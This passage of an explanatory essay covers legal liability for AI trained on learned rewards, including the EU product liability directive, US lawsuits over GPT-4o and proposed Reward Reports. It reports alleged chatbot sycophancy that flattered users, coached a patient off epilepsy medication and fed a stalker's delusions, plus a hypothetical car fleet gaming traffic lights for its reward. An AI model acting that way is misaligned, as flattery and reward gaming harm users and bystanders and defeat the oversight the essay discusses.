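The new directive counts software as a product. The directive's preamble adds that developers of AI systems should count as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), a news item. A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect", and judges must consider any ability it has to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product's release, but not if the defect came from software or an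 update within its control. A company that makes a safe chatbot dangerous by retraining it on users' ratings therefore can't defend itself by showing that the first version was safe. If Matthias's lift had injured the executive instead of making him late, and its makers could still update its software, they would also struggle to argue that it had changed since it left the factory.

Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict this defence. Researchers already know how to test for flattery, so the defence would be little help to a company that hadn't run the tests.

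An injured person rarely has access to a developer's records. Under the directive, once she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose its evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. For a learned reward, this could include the labelling instructions, signal weights and test results. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Even after disclosure, technical complexity may make it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its connection to the harm. The court must then presume whichever of these she has shown to be likely, unless the developer proves otherwise. She could therefore win even if nobody learned whether the flattery came from the annotators, $\beta$ or the base model.

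These rules cover destroyed data only if it isn't used for professional purposes, so the historian would get nothing for her interviews. She would have a claim if the agent had deleted her family photographs. For the interviews, she would have to rely on her contract or on national law.

When several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the company that pays can try to recover part of it from the others. A company doesn't owe less because a third party, such as the users who rewarded flattery, also contributed to the harm. A court can reduce the amount if the injured person was also at fault, but the company can't use its terms of service to exclude the claim.

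The directive covers only some of the people behind a learned reward:

| Party | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Company that develops and sells the chatbot | Liable as its manufacturer |
| Company that substantially changes another company's model, outside that company's control, and sells the result | Liable as a manufacturer, except for defects in parts it didn't affect |
| Maker of a component | Liable if the component made the product defective, unless the defect came from the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions |
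| Author of free, open-source software | Exempt if the software isn't part of a commercial activity |
| Annotator, or user who rates answers | Not among the liable parties |

A court might decide that a borrowed reward model isn't a component of the finished chatbot, since the chatbot normally runs without it. A researcher who only publishes a paper about a training method doesn't seem to have made a product.

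An annotator could in principle be liable for negligence, but a claimant would have to show that she owed him a duty of care and that the harm would not have happened without her label. He would almost certainly fail, because one annotator's vote made so little difference in the flattery example.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

In the United States, people who say GPT-4o harmed them or their relatives have sued OpenAI for negligence and defective design. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the mother of a 24-year-old woman who died by suicide alleges that OpenAI designed the model to flatter users and keep them talking, compressed months of safety testing into a week before the model's first release, and made it more sycophantic with an update in April 2025. Her daughter died in July 2025, more than two months after OpenAI withdrew that update, so the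 claim can't rest on that update alone. The complaint alleges that later updates, including better memory, also deepened users' attachment to the model.

Claimants trying to connect such behaviour to training on users' approval can cite OpenAI's acknowledgement that it added a reward based on users' ratings. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* goes further, saying that OpenAI gave more weight to user satisfaction and that the model therefore learned to please people immediately instead of helping them. OpenAI has not published how it weighted its rewards, so claimants would probably need its internal records to prove how much this one mattered.

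IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a case that closely resembles the invented heart patient's. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer who died in February 2026, allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her epilepsy medicine and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. They point out that OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't let users override its rule on copyrighted text but gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," they argue in the complaint. The allegations are unproven. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that it had since discontinued the model.

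Some legal claims depend less on how the model was trained. In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman alleges that GPT-4o encouraged the delusions of a former boyfriend who was stalking her. According to her complaint, OpenAI's automated safety system deactivated his account, a staff member restored it, and the company did nothing after she reported him. If she proves this, a court could find OpenAI negligent for how it handled his account, regardless of what made the model so agreeable. She hasn't had direct access to his chat logs, so her account of the conversations relies largely on what he sent her.

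Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users and makes them dependent. To prove deception, the states can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew, without identifying which reward caused the sycophancy.

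So far, the courts have mostly dealt with procedure. In the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a judge agreed in February to coordinate twelve suits but did not rule on whether their allegations were true. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents some of the claimants, filed three more suits in October and expects them to join the others.

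OpenAI disputes its liability. In a case over the death of a 16-year-old, it attributed any harm at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In suits over a mass shooting in Florida, it argued that ChatGPT isn't a product, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If a court agreed, strict product liability would not apply, whereas the EU's directive treats software as a product. The claimants amended their suits, and OpenAI asked the court in late November to dismiss those too, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*. By then, no court appears to have found that GPT-4o's training was negligent or its design defective.

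The choice of defendants also shows how far claimants try to extend liability. Kristie Carrier and the claimant in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) are each suing three OpenAI entities and Sam Altman. Neither is suing annotators, users who rated answers or the researchers who published RLHF. Carrier's complaint says that Microsoft supplied the computing power for GPT-4o, but doesn't name Microsoft as a defendant. It names Altman because he allegedly personally overruled his safety team.

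### A record of the reward

Courts would find it easier to judge a reward designer's decisions if she had written them down at the time. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers of reinforcement learning systems keep such a record, called a Reward Report. They would record which kinds of feedback the system uses, which performance measures the designers considered, and why the designers thought the chosen rewards, actions and observations were appropriate. They would also specify when they must update the report in light of how the system behaves. The proposal builds on existing templates for documenting models and datasets.

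Gilbert and colleagues ask when a self-driving car company's algorithm might take control of public roads without permission to benefit its own fleet. It could do so by gaming traffic signals. Suppose the lights at a junction stay green for longer when sensors detect a queue, and the company rewards its cars for shortening passengers' journeys. The fleet learns to send empty cars to queue there just before its passengers arrive. Each time, five passengers save 30 seconds each, or 150 seconds, while 40 other drivers lose 10 seconds each, or 400 seconds. The reward goes up even though road users lose 250 seconds overall. Suppose that one day the traffic also delays an ambulance and a patient dies.

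The company can truthfully say that nobody told the cars to do this. But a Reward Report would show that the reward counted only passengers' time, and whether the designers had considered other drivers. Suppose the report also required a review if waiting times on side roads rose by 10%. If they had risen by 15% two months before the patient died, the company should have known that something was wrong, even if nobody had predicted this behavior.

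The report could also help a court divide liability. If the city had read it and agreed to let the fleet influence the lights, the city would find it harder to blame the company alone. If another firm had supplied a simulator in which the lights ran on fixed timers, the trick would never have appeared in testing. The company might then have a claim against that firm, depending on what the company had asked it to supply.

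For a chatbot, the report could include the labelling instructions, the choice of annotators, the weight of each signal and the value of $\beta$. If OpenAI had prepared one before the April 2025 update, it would have had to explain why it was adding users' ratings. A reviewer could then have asked which test would reveal flattery.

Developers have a reason to keep Reward Reports vague, since claimants can use them in court, as Wan's parents are using the Model Spec. The European Union's disclosure rule only partly solves this problem because it applies to evidence the developer already has. A company that never wrote down why it chose a weight has no explanation to hand over. Gilbert and colleagues want Reward Reports to be part of outside oversight in safety-critical areas, which would let regulators object to a vague report before anyone is hurt.

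In 2026, the major developers publish parts of what a Reward Report would contain. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution explain how the companies want their models to behave, but a Reward Report would also record what they actually rewarded. OpenAI discusses particular rewards in its accounts of the flattery and the goblins, but it wrote them after the problems appeared, so they can't show what it expected beforehand. Some open developers publish their preference data and copies of their models from each stage of training. Outsiders can use these to rerun parts of the training, but still need the designers to explain why they chose those rewards.
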